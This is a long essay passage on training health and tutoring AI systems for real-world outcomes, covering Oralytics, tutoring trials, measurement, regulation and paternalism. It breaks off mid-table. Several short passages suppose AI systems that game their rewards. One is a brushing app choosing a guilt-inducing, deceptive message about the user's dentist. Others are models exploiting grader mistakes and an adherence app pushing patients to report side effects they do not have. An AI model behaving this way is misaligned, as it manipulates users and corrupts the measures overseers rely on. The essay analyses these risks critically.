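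In the follow-up trial, the system sends a prompt half the time at random and learns only when to send it. Among the first 20 people to finish, participants brushed within three hours after the system's chosen time in 58.8% of half-days, compared with 48.8% for the times they had provided. This shows that the system improved the timing of prompts, but not yet that it improved brushing. The trial is due to enrol 230 people, only some of whom will get the coaching, and to finish in September 2027, according to Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*.

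### Does the cost respect the user?

The cost term should make Oralytics pester users less, which benefits those who dislike being pestered, whatever the developers' reasons for including it. But the term would represent users' wishes only if it depended on those wishes in some way.

*Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains that too many messages can annoy users and make them stop responding. The algorithm considers only the immediate effect of a message, so the developers added a penalty for sending messages as a rough substitute for the brushing that would be lost later. They chose the size of the penalty by simulating trials with many different values and comparing total brushing quality, on average and for users who brushed less than most. Annoyance that didn't reduce anyone's brushing would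 not have affected the comparison.

Having no penalty for prompts gave the worst results in every simulation. But when simulated users stayed fairly responsive despite frequent prompts, average brushing was best with no extra penalty for prompting good brushers.

The developers first planned to set both costs at 100. But in a pilot with nine people, those who had recently received more prompts brushed for longer, which suggested that the prompts weren't tiring them. The developers reduced the costs to 80 and 40. They kept both costs because they had little confidence in such a small pilot, which had also implied that prompts immediately made people brush worse. In explaining these choices, they don't discuss whether the participants found the prompts annoying.

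So the cost term protects future compliance. If a user hates the prompts but obeys every one, the algorithm has no reason to send her fewer than it sends to someone who enjoys them. The developers openly describe brushing quality as the true target throughout. The cost term also leaves out some of the burden on participants, including reminders to open the app. The app could collect an updated schedule of prompts only when the participant opened it, so research staff were to text anyone who had not opened it for five days and phone them after another five days without opening it.

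This matters little for toothbrushing, because the prompts are mild and most people can silence a phone. A developer who wanted to respect users' wishes could ask each person how many prompts they want and never send more than that. A penalty for sending prompts is a poor substitute for this limit because a large enough gain in brushing can outweigh it.

### Informing, reminding, persuading and manipulating

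The cost term in Oralytics counts prompts regardless of how they work, but most people would object much more to some kinds of prompt than to others sent just as often.

| Kind of influence | Example | Reward that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Informing gives the user a relevant fact | "You brushed for 70 seconds last night. Dentists recommend 120." | How accurately she can later say how long she brushes and how long she should, whatever she then does |
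| Reminding brings back something she already intends to do | "It's ten o'clock, when you said you'd brush." | The share of her own plans that she carries out, with nothing extra for exceeding them |
| Persuading gives her honest reasons to change her plans | "You usually skip Fridays, but plaque builds up then too. Could you try tonight?" | A change that lasts after the messages stop and that she still approves of once she knows how they worked |
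| Manipulating gets round her judgment, for example by deceiving her or playing on her guilt | "Your dentist will be so upset with you tonight." (The dentist has no idea.) | Seconds of brushing tonight, with a free choice of wording |

The reward in the last row favours whatever message works, whether or not it is manipulative. An honest reminder may well work best for someone who simply forgets to brush. But if the factual message adds 5 seconds of brushing and the message about the dentist adds 12, an algorithm trained on brushing alone will choose the one about the dentist.

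Adding a penalty for each prompt could make this worse. If the penalty is 8 seconds, the factual message has a net value of −3 seconds and is no longer worth sending, while the manipulative one is still worth 4 seconds. Penalizing only the number of messages gives the system an incentive to make each one as forceful as possible.

Oralytics avoids this problem because its algorithm can't choose what a prompt says. A developer who let a language model write the prompts, and rewarded it when users brushed, would lose that protection and have to check the messages.

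The boundaries between these kinds of influence are not always clear. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* lists Oralytics's gift prompts under "reciprocity", the tendency to return a favour. The gift is real, so the prompt doesn't deceive participants, but feeling indebted to an app gives them no reason to think their teeth need brushing. A useful test is whether a message would still work if the user knew how it was supposed to work. Reminders pass easily, and the message about the dentist probably fails. The gifts might pass, since people often accept rewards for doing something they find tedious. The test is imperfect because guilt can affect even people who know how the message works.

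### A patient who stops taking her tablets

Toothbrushing is good for almost everyone, so Oralytics can usually treat a missed session as a lapse. But a missed tablet may be a lapse or a decision not to take it, and a measure of adherence counts both the same way.

Suppose a woman of seventy takes a tablet for high blood pressure every day, and an app tracks the share of the month's 30 doses that she takes. After ten days she starts to feel dizzy whenever she stands up, so she stops. The app could respond in several ways:

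- It persuades her to start again after she has missed two doses. She takes 28 of the 30, and adherence is 93%.
- It asks why she stopped and puts her in touch with her doctor, who replaces the drug after five days. She takes 25 doses, and adherence is 83%.
- It puts her in touch with her doctor, who agrees that she is better off without the drug. Nobody changes the prescription in the app, so adherence is 33%.

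The first response gets the highest score and is probably the worst for her. Adherence is a reasonable proxy for health only if the prescription is right, and her dizziness suggests it may not be. The drugs tested in CAST increased deaths, so perfect adherence to them would have put a patient at greater risk. Training the app on blood pressure instead might not help, because the tablets could keep lowering her blood pressure while the dizziness caused her to fall.

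The app shouldn't simply accept her decision either. Stopping some drugs suddenly is dangerous, and the dizziness might have another cause. A good response would tell her this, urge her to speak to her doctor or pharmacist, and stop the routine reminders in the meantime.

A developer could encourage that response by not counting doses missed after a patient reports a side effect. But the app could then improve its score by encouraging forgetful patients to report side effects they don't have, so someone else would need to confirm the reports. A better measure is whether she is following the plan that she and her doctor currently agree on. If she understands the risks and still refuses the drug, the plan contains no tablets, so the app has nothing to remind her about. The measure then depends partly on her choices, which is appropriate when she is the one who has to live with the dizziness.

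### When an app does as well as a coach

The best evidence that an app can match a human coach at changing behaviour comes from a 2025 trial by Mathioudakis and colleagues in JAMA. The researchers randomly referred about half of 368 overweight adults with prediabetes (blood sugar above normal but below the threshold for diabetes) to a year of remote coaching by trained people. The rest got a phone app and a digital scale, but no human coach. *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, a follow-up analysis, describes the app as fully automated, with personal recommendations and adaptive notifications. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, which adjusts its actions according to their results, personalized the notifications.

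To meet the main goal, participants had to keep their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, below 6.5% and do at least one of three things: lose at least 5% of their weight, lose at least 4% and exercise at least 150 minutes a week, or lower their HbA1c by at least 0.2 percentage points. The overall result in the table comes from the review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, and the rest from another review, *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*.

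| Result | App | Human coach |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the combined goal | 31.7% | 31.9% |
| Lost at least 5% of their weight | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| Lost at least 4% and exercised enough | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| Lowered HbA1c enough (only those with raised HbA1c at the start) | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Weekly exercise | 210 minutes | 174 minutes |
| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed the programme | 63.9% | 50.3% |

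The app met the trial's standard for being no worse than the coaches, though the results are compatible with a success rate up to 8.2 percentage points lower. The trial had no group without a programme, so it doesn't show how much either programme helped. It also compared whole programmes, so we can't tell whether the learned notifications mattered more than other parts, such as the bathroom scale.

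The success rates were similar, but they may have differed among people who started their programme. If everyone who reached the goal had started, about 34% of those who started with the app succeeded, compared with 39% of those who started with a coach. Coaching may do more for people who start, while the app reaches more people. But those who made the effort to start with a coach may already have been more determined.

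Suppose the participants had said afterwards that they would rather have had a human coach. If they preferred coaches only because they expected better results, the preference wouldn't matter. The outcomes were the same, so the trial gives no good reason to expect better results from a coach, and the two programmes served people equally well. But if they preferred coaches because they enjoyed talking to someone who took an interest in them, the coaches served them better, by giving them something good that blood tests and scales can't measure.

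The app seems to have better figures for starting and completing, but these are weak evidence of what people like. Opening an app takes less effort than attending sixteen weekly sessions, and someone may finish a programme because it is convenient while wishing for better company. The figures still matter because a programme can't help people who never start it.

When two programmes have equally good outcomes, the choice between them should therefore depend on what people want, just as a developer might use ratings to choose among tutors that all meet a minimum standard. Health services should offer both programmes where possible. If a service can afford coaches for only a few people, the app would probably help the rest more than a place on a waiting list, even if most of them would prefer a coach.

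### Empowering people or pushing them

Companies often describe health apps as empowering. Jessica Morley and Luciano Floridi argue in *The Limits of Empowerment* (2020) that this description has conceptual, ethical and methodological problems. They prefer to think of these tools as digital companions that mediate between the people who give clinical advice and those who receive it. The balance between the patient taking charge and others looking after her could then vary with the circumstances.

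Their criticism applies well to an app trained on adherence. If the developer chose the goal and the app succeeds by getting the user to comply, it is odd to say that the user has gained power. The woman with the dizziness has more control over her treatment when the app helps her question the prescription, but giving that help lowers the app's score.

The obvious reply to the paternalism objection is that people install these apps because they want to be pushed. Someone who means to brush her teeth every night but keeps falling asleep on the sofa gets more control over her life from a well-timed prompt, just as she would from an alarm clock. This is a good reply for reminders, and it shows that influence is not wrong in itself.

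Choosing to use a health app doesn't imply consent to every kind of influence. Someone who wants help to brush more doesn't necessarily want an app to make her feel guilty, and a person who installed an app to lose weight may later decide that she is happy as she is. People can turn off an alarm clock if they change their minds about getting up, but an app trained only on weight loss gets no reward for letting a user change her mind, and may get more reward for persuading her to keep trying.

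## What a developer must prove and answer for

A developer can support the claim that people enjoy a weight-loss app by asking them, but needs much more evidence to claim that the app makes them lose weight. Users might have lost the weight anyway, they might regain it later, or a determined minority might account for the whole result. A developer who trains on ratings can mostly ignore these questions, because ratings are what the training is meant to raise. Showing that a new version pleases people more than the old one still requires a comparison, but a company with millions of users can make it in a day. A developer who trains on outcomes claims to change people's health or learning, and so has to show that the system caused the change, how long it lasts and which users benefit.

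### Control groups and the effect of an offer

During the 2025–26 school year, 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to Goblins, a maths practice website with an AI tutor. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that those who solved at least two problems a week did better on the year-end test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. The organization that commissioned the study equated the difference to about three extra months of learning. But motivated students probably practise more and do better in tests, so Goblins may have caused all, some or none of the difference.

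To find out, researchers need a control group of similar people who don't get the tool. The safest way to make the groups similar is to assign people at random. Motivated students then end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, and so do students who differ in ways nobody thought to measure.

Researchers usually report the difference between the groups in standard deviations, which measure how spread out the scores are. If a test has an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 15, about two-thirds of students typically score between 45 and 75, and an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is 3 points. Using standard deviations lets researchers compare trials that used different tests, but only roughly.

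Many people who are offered a tool never use it. Suppose a school offers a tutor to 100 randomly chosen students. Forty use it and each gain 10 points as a result, while the other sixty ignore it. The intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of the offer on everyone who received it, is 4 points. Leaving out the sixty would bring back the problem with Goblins. A school deciding whether to buy the tutor also needs the average for everyone offered it, because some of its own students will ignore it too. Researchers can estimate the effect on users by dividing 4 by the share who used the tutor, 0.4, to get 10. This estimate is correct only if the offer had no effect on the students who didn't use the tutor.

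Random assignment also can't correct for students who drop out before the final test. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes a trial of Medly, an AI tutor, among British students preparing for GCSE science exams. It reports an intention-to-treat effect of 0.33 standard deviations, but 30.7% of the 929 students who took the first test didn't take the last one. The dropout rate was 33.2% in the control group and 27.7% in the Medly group. This uneven dropout could have raised or lowered the measured effect, depending on which students left.

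### Four trials of AI tutors

Trials published in 2026 had very different results. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) found a clear gain in Sierra Leone, while *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found a small one in Tennessee. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) found that grades fell at the University of Maryland. *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (OpenAI, 2026) gives early results for study mode, a version of ChatGPT that guides students through problems.

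| Trial | Students | What one group was offered | What the other group did | Effect of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils in grades 7 and 8 | Gemini in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks | Ordinary lessons | +0.258 standard deviations |
| Tennessee | Pupils in grades 6 to 8 who were behind in maths | Khan Academy with an AI tutor, over two school years | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | +0.06 to +0.08 standard deviations a year |
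| Maryland | 2,379 undergraduates | An AI assistant on the course website for a term | The same or similar courses without it | −0.37 standard deviations in final grades, comparing sections of the same course |
| Study mode | Over 300 college students | Study mode in a 40-minute session before each exam | Google and YouTube, without AI summaries | About 15% higher in microeconomics, no clear difference in neuroscience |

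In Sierra Leone, the researchers randomly chose half the maths classrooms in each school and grade to use Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini that mostly asks questions instead of giving solutions. Pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, and teachers planned the lessons and led a discussion afterwards. All the teachers received the same training before anyone knew which classrooms would get Gemini. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which group each pupil was in.

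The gain would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, so there is strong evidence that the lessons helped but little evidence of how much. Google's announcement, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), equates the eight-week gain to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. This implies that a typical year adds only 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations, because the comparison is with low- and middle-income countries, where pupils tend to progress slowly.

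The announcement also mentions gains of 1.8 to 2.5 years where pupils met the target of 12 hours' use. Those figures come from an estimate of 0.38 standard deviations, which attributes the whole effect to the 69% of pupils who reached 12 hours. But pupils who reached only ten hours presumably learned something, and some classrooms more than doubled the target. Google and Fab AI also estimate a gain of 0.016 standard deviations per hour, and at that rate 12 hours would add only about 0.19.

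Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 middle schools in one Tennessee county. They randomly chose one or two grades in each school to use Khan Academy, a maths practice website, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in daily sessions for pupils who had fallen behind. In 14 of the schools, the other grades also used practice software in those sessions. The gains were small, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI. The median pupil messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

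Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, preferred a different figure from the same paper, an implied effect of 0.14 standard deviations for pupils who took part for a full year. "That's the number I want to anchor on," Khan wrote in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. His choice is defensible because the lower figures include pupils who had caught up and left the sessions. But the trial compared one whole programme with another, so neither figure isolates the effect of the AI tutor.

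The Maryland result is the hardest to believe. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access to the assistant ever used it. If the whole fall in grades came from using it, those students' grades must have fallen by about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 divided by 0.15), which would take an average student to the bottom 1%. Few instructors had switched the assistant to its tutoring mode, and only two still had that mode on at the end of the term.

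The assistant could have affected students who never opened it, for example by changing how their instructors taught. Chance is at least as likely an explanation. The researchers randomized the 30 instructors rather than the 2,379 students, so a few strict markers in one group could make a large difference, and final grades depend on the instructor in a way that Oxford MeasurEd's tests don't. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, a conference version of the paper, reports a fall of 0.29 across all courses, which just misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The trial is a good reason not to assume that access helps, but it is weak evidence that access does harm.

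OpenAI's trial can't show whether study mode teaches better than ordinary ChatGPT, because no group used ordinary ChatGPT. The diabetes-prevention trial had a similar gap, since everyone in it got a programme. The Turkish experiment by Bastani and colleagues included both kinds of tool, so it could show that hints made a difference. OpenAI blames technical problems for some of the time students lost in the neuroscience session. That may be right, but a developer should look as readily for accidents behind a good result as behind a disappointing one.

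### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is how much students used the tools. Teachers in Sierra Leone built Gemini into lessons, so pupils could hardly avoid it, while students in Maryland had to seek the assistant out. There was also more room for improvement in Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, than in Tennessee, where many of the control pupils were practising on other software.

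Use alone doesn't seem to be enough to improve learning. Gallegos (2026, *Guidance Over Adoption*) ran two randomized trials with about 300 econometrics students in Chile, all of whom could use an AI assistant made for the course. Emails encouraging students to try it before the midterm increased use but not scores. Before the final exam, Gallegos sent a new random selection of students advice on using it as a tutor, such as asking for practice questions and working step by step. Their exam scores rose by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly on questions that required written reasoning.

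The largest of these trials also suggests that it matters who fits the tool to the course. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, let instructors design their own AI activities, including practice tutors and role-plays, and randomly assigned classes to start at once or a term later. In supervised exams, scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers compared classes and 0.32 when they compared students. But instructors who had proposed their own designs presumably cared more about them than most teachers would about software somebody else had chosen.

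Students' course evaluations in that trial changed by an estimated −0.1 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. A university that judged the new activities by course evaluations would have concluded that they did nothing or were slightly unwelcome.

Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found that students with unrestricted access to an AI tutor did better than students who had to read on their own first, so the lesson is not simply that tutors should hold back. The 334 students in the experiment were preparing for an exam with a reward attached, which may have given them a reason to use the tutor well. The best explanation for the trials' different results is probably that AI tutors help students who work with them and do little for the rest, but the trials differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

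### How long the gains last

None of the four trials shows that students still knew more months later. In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable effect of the first year's programme on scores after the summer, but the first-year effect was so small (0.02 standard deviations) that any remaining effect would have been too small for them to detect.

Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, isolated the AI's effect by giving more than 6,000 middle-school pupils the same practice software with or without AI help. Pupils with AI help recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts but got through fewer questions. On a test a week later, the AI's benefit was at best marginal. It appeared mainly when the software also made pupils master each exercise before moving on, and mostly on material they had practised.

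Evidence goes out of date because developers keep changing their models. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks of the Sierra Leone trial. The researchers allowed this because real classrooms also get whatever version is current. Their reasoning is sensible for a school deciding whether to use Gemini at all. A developer also has to show that gains last, so it could run a short trial after each major update and an occasional long one.

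### Measuring an outcome is not training on it

According to their developers' descriptions, none of the four tools had learned from students' later test scores. Study mode runs on instructions that OpenAI wrote with teachers and other experts. Google tuned Guided Learning to put understanding before answers, and Khan Academy configured Khanmigo to coach. The Maryland assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4o with access to course materials. The good results therefore support careful design and teaching, but we can learn little about training on outcomes from either the good results or the bad ones.

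A trial is also a poor source of training rewards. Pupils in Sierra Leone exchanged 113,344 messages with Gemini, but the trial produced only one average difference between two groups. Google can use that result to decide whether to keep Guided Learning, but not which messages to reinforce. Because pupils shared devices, the researchers couldn't match conversations to individual test results. They plan to connect particular teaching moves to outcomes in future trials, which would bring them much closer to a usable training signal.

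### When the developer designs the measure

OpenAI is building a system that could make that connection routine. The Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, announced in March 2026, uses automatic classifiers to find "learning moments" in students' conversations with ChatGPT. Automatic graders score whether the student achieved their objective and whether the model followed good teaching practice. Other graders track the same student over time. Students also take established tests of abilities such as critical thinking and memory, and schools can add exam results or attendance.

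Besides scores, the Suite tracks how far students direct their own studies, how long they persist with something difficult, how they plan and reflect on their work, how productively they engage, and what they remember from earlier conversations. The reward that trained EDUARDO leaves out several of these, but they are harder to measure than scores. If a student closes ChatGPT and struggles with a problem on paper for half an hour, she is persisting, but her transcript shows only that she left.

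OpenAI developed the Suite with the University of Tartu in Estonia and the SCALE Initiative at Stanford, and is testing it with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. There are no published results on their learning so far. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's November 2026 report on its work with governments, notes that the report contains no measured learning outcomes. The report does contain survey figures from Estonia's national programme, including an average satisfaction score of 3.07 out of 5 for the programme's learning app, from 182 people.

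OpenAI also intends to use the Suite to "improve models based on those outcomes", which is worrying because the same company would then write the graders, train its models to do well on them and show schools the results. Training would teach the models to do whatever the graders reward by mistake, as it did at ETH Zurich, and the company would have little commercial reason to look for errors in its favour.

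Developers should have some part in measurement, because they have the conversations and the money. K-12 Dive reported that Khan Academy had not run a randomized trial of Khanmigo itself, partly because of the expense. Developers should help pay for the test while somebody else controls it. Google did roughly this in Sierra Leone by hiring Oxford MeasurEd and registering its analysis in advance. *StudentBench* (2026), which compared AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, never let the AI tutors see the final test and told them not to speculate about it.

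OpenAI appears to accept much of this. According to the Korean summary, its November report says that usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and advises governments to require independent evaluations that suppliers can't refuse. The obvious next step would be to apply that advice to the Suite by keeping at least one independent exam out of everything OpenAI uses to train or choose its models.

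### Scores against motivation

A developer who has proved an effect on each outcome must still decide how to weigh one outcome against another. Suppose one version of a tutor raises test scores by 0.20 standard deviations and lowers motivation by 0.10, while a second raises scores by 0.10 and leaves motivation unchanged. If a unit of motivation counts *w* times as much as a unit of score, the first version is worth 0.20 − 0.10*w* and the second 0.10. The first is better when *w* is below 1, and the second when *w* is above 1. A larger trial would measure the effects more precisely, but it would not determine *w*.

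Students who rate a tutor make these trade-offs themselves, even if badly. With an outcome target, someone else has to choose the weights, and leaving motivation out sets its weight to zero. OpenAI says school systems and educators should guide these trade-offs. That seems right for schools, which already make such choices and answer to parents for them, provided the developer tells the schools what the weights are.

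Motivation can fall without any gain in learning. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reports on a randomized trial in which using AI in teaching undermined learning, and students found their classes less interesting, enjoyable and important. A developer should therefore check that results have improved before defending a drop in motivation as a trade-off.

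### Who gains and who loses

In Sierra Leone, the effect of Guided Learning was 0.195 standard deviations larger for each standard deviation higher that a pupil started. If that relationship is linear, a pupil who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and one who started one below gained about 0.06. The lessons would have done nothing for a pupil who started 1.3 below. Google and Fab AI acknowledge the problem and suspect that reading, digital skills and motivation are the main barriers for weaker pupils.

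A developer who trains on the average gain has no reason to fix this and may make it worse. If an hour of tutoring raises a strong pupil's score more than a weak one's, the average rises fastest when the tutor gets better at teaching strong pupils. The developer could give more weight to gains by pupils who start behind, or require every group to reach some minimum. Either would probably lower the average, but a school might reasonably think that worth it.

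Helping some pupils more than others is not as bad as helping some while harming others. In Sierra Leone, strong pupils' progress did not obviously harm weak ones, although both gave up half their ordinary maths lessons. In Maryland, the estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to university. The doubts about the overall result also apply to this estimate, but if it is even partly right, a tool that students hadn't asked for did the most harm to those with the least support at home. At a minimum, developers should publish results by where students started, since an average can hide either pattern.

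### Following people after they stop

A developer can use a thumbs-up rating without knowing who gave it. To find out whether an AI tutor helped a student pass an exam in June, however, the developer must connect the result to a conversation in January, so at least one organization has to keep a key that links the two. Removing names from transcripts protects students from a casual reader, but the data are not anonymous as long as the key exists.

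In Sierra Leone, sharing tablets protected pupils' privacy but also kept the researchers from learning which conversations had worked. The Suite is meant to follow individual learners, and it tracks things more personal than marks. A record that someone gave up easily at sixteen could interest an employer or a university long after she last used ChatGPT.

Health outcomes are even more sensitive, and the most important ones appear late. A developer that wanted to know whether its app had prevented strokes would need access to users' medical records for years, including those of people who had deleted the app, because leaving them out could make it look more effective than it was. The best solution is probably for an independent body to hold the records, give the developer only totals, and destroy the key to the records on a fixed date. Totals are enough to prove an effect but not to train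 on individual outcomes, so developers who want to train this way have a reason to ask for more data than proof requires.

European data-protection law treats health data as a special category, which organizations may generally process only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent. In Sierra Leone, the researchers obtained consent from parents and teachers and agreement from the pupils. Such consent covers a trial with an end date more easily than a product that keeps measuring its users.

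### What the law requires

In the United States, a company that advertises a benefit must have evidence for it before making the claim. In January 2016 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, announced that the maker of the brain-training programme Lumosity would pay $2 million to settle charges of deceiving customers. The company had claimed that its games would help people perform better at work and school and delay memory loss in old age. Even if players enjoyed the games and got better at them, that didn't show any benefit outside the games. The settlement required the company to have competent and reliable scientific evidence before making such claims again.

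The settlement binds only that company, but the rule behind it also covers AI tutors. The Sierra Leone trial would give some support to an advertisement saying that Gemini raises maths scores in similar teacher-led lessons, but the same claim about American students working alone would go well beyond what the trial showed.

For a health app, the wording of a claim can also decide whether American law treats it as a medical device. The law exempts software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies this distinction in its guidance on general wellness products, revised in January 2026. An app that promises to help people keep a healthy weight is a wellness product, while one that promises to treat obesity is not. A low-risk app may also say that healthy habits can help reduce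 the risk of a condition such as type 2 diabetes, if the link is well established. The revised guidance is more lenient toward wearable devices that estimate measurements such as blood pressure, as long as their makers offer them for wellness and not for managing a disease.

Medical device rules give developers an incentive to be vague about what an app is for, because a more honest description brings a heavier burden of proof. A developer who trains an app to lower blood pressure in people with hypertension, and says so, is probably making a medical device. The developer might hope to avoid the rules by advertising the same app for "healthier habits", although the FDA can look at a product's design as well as its advertising to decide what it is for.

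The European Union's AI Act, which depends less on advertising, classes as high-risk any AI system intended to evaluate learning outcomes in educational and vocational institutions at all levels, including when the results steer a student's learning. Developers of such systems will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The Act already bans inferring students' emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons, so a developer can't measure motivation in European schools that way.

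Under the Act, an AI tutor that tests pupils and uses the results to choose their next lesson would probably be high-risk when a school uses it, but an Italian course that an adult buys for herself probably wouldn't be. The Act doesn't require the developer to show that anyone learns more in either case.

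## The paternalism objection, premise by premise

A developer can prove that a tutor raises test scores and still have no answer for a user who never wanted hers raised. Her complaint amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. A developer who trains a system for an outcome acts on the developer's own view of what is good for users.
2. Where a user's request conflicts with the outcome target, the system follows the target.
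3. Following the target in such a case, for the user's own good and without her consent, is paternalism.
4. Paternalism towards competent adults is wrong unless something important outweighs it.

Anyone who accepts all four premises must conclude that developers wrong the adults who use these systems, unless the benefits are large enough to make up for it.

The argument does not cover children. According to Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Stuart Mill thought that anyone who proposes paternalism towards an adult of sound mind bears the burden of proof, but that with a child the burden falls on whoever resists it. Many of the students in the tutoring trials were children, and their schools were already deciding what they should learn. The objection has much more force against a general assistant that adults use for tasks ranging from spreadsheets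 to medical questions.

### Three definitions of paternalism

Dworkin defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, only because you believe it will benefit her or promote her interests or values. Failing to act can count too. Clear cases include threats, lies and withholding information she has a right to.

Other philosophers define paternalism by its motive. *Recent Work on: Paternalism* (Begon 2016) surveys several such accounts, including one that Seana Shiffrin proposed in 2000. For Shiffrin, paternalism means substituting your judgment for another person's, on the assumption that yours is better, in a matter that concerns her interests or is properly hers to control. It need not restrict anyone's liberty. If a friend asks you to help put up some shelves, refusing because you are busy isn't paternalistic, but it is paternalistic to refuse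 because you think learning carpentry would do him good and don't trust him to learn without a push.

Jonathan Quong's 2011 definition is narrower in one way. The act has to aim at the other person's good and be motivated partly by a negative judgment about her ability to look after that good herself. Quong's example is refusing to lend someone £50 for fear that he will spend it on heroin. But if a person merely lacks information through no fault of her own, Quong doesn't count acting on that as a negative judgment of her.

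The choice of definition matters for AI. Suppose two companies offer assistants that give hints instead of full solutions. One does it to cut computing costs, and the other because its developers think people ought to work things out for themselves. The users get the same hints, but only the second company could be paternalist on Shiffrin's or Quong's account.

### Soft and hard, means and ends

Paternalism can also be soft or hard, though writers use these labels inconsistently. A soft paternalist intervenes only to make sure that a choice is voluntary and informed, and then respects it. Mill's example is a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. If nobody present speaks his language, a bystander may hold him back until he understands the danger. If he already understands it and wants to cross, a soft paternalist lets him go, while a hard paternalist thinks it may be right to stop him anyway.

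People can also interfere with someone's means or ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who tries to jump out of a window because he believes he will float to the ground. Stopping him corrects a mistake about how to get what he wants. If he instead jumps because he thinks spontaneity is important, stopping him overrules his values.

A soft paternalist tutor would tell the student with the homework deadline that people who copy solutions tend to do badly in the exam, ask whether she still wants the answer, and give it to her if she says yes. Few people would object to that. It is harder to decide when her yes is voluntary. Joel Feinberg, who developed soft paternalism, thought that ignorance, faulty reasoning and a disturbed emotional state all make a choice less voluntary, and Begon points out that few decisions are entirely free of these. A student at ten past eleven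 at night, with work due in the morning, is tired and anxious. If that is enough reason to set her request aside, a developer can do the same with a large share of late-night requests. Richard Arneson has objected that some people's settled values include deciding quickly, so they may not want to be slowed down.

*Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (Cholbi, 2016) offers an explanation for why most philosophers think interfering with a person's ends is worse than interfering with their means. A mother who has recovered from alcoholism wants her adult son not to drink. If he has already decided not to, she might hide an invitation from a friend who drinks heavily. She might instead exaggerate the dangers of alcohol so that he decides against it, or steer him away from bars and advertisements for years so that drinking never occurs to him. She deceives him in all three cases, but hiding the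 invitation only takes over carrying out his plan, whereas exaggerating the dangers takes over making the plan, which is much closer to who he is.

By the same reasoning, keeping alcohol out of his sight is worse still, since he never gets to consider it. Health apps can easily do something similar. Kühler (2021), in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, imagines an app that suggests recipes and leaves out certain foods without telling the user, because of what it has learned about her health. The user would probably find this less annoying than a nagging reminder about a diet she had chosen, but on Cholbi's account it could easily be the more serious interference.

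### An assistant, a fitness app and a cancer system

The best-known medical example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments to doctors. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, argued that such systems could make medicine more paternalistic again if their value judgments were fixed and hidden. According to McDougall's description, quoted in *Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020), Watson sorted treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended), and ranked them using statistics on disease-free survival. Doctors could also look up each treatment's side effects.

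Suppose a violinist has two options, with invented figures. Treatment A gives her an 80% chance of being free of the disease in five years and a 30% chance of permanent numbness in her fingers. For treatment B, the figures are 76% and 3%. If numbness would be *w* times as bad for her as the cancer's return, then:

- A is worth 0.80 − 0.30*w*
- B is worth 0.76 − 0.03*w*

B is better for her if *w* is more than about 0.15. A ranking by survival alone sets *w* at zero, so it puts A first for everyone. She might well think that losing the violin is at least a sixth as bad as the cancer coming back. If so, the ranking is wrong for her even though every number in it is correct.

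The three definitions give different verdicts on this case and on two more ordinary ones.

| Case | Dworkin: interference without consent | Shiffrin: substituted judgment | Quong: negative judgment of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general assistant gives an adult a hint when she asked for the answer | Only if she had a right to the answer | Yes, if the developer assumes it knows better what she should learn | Yes, if the developer doubts she would make the effort herself |
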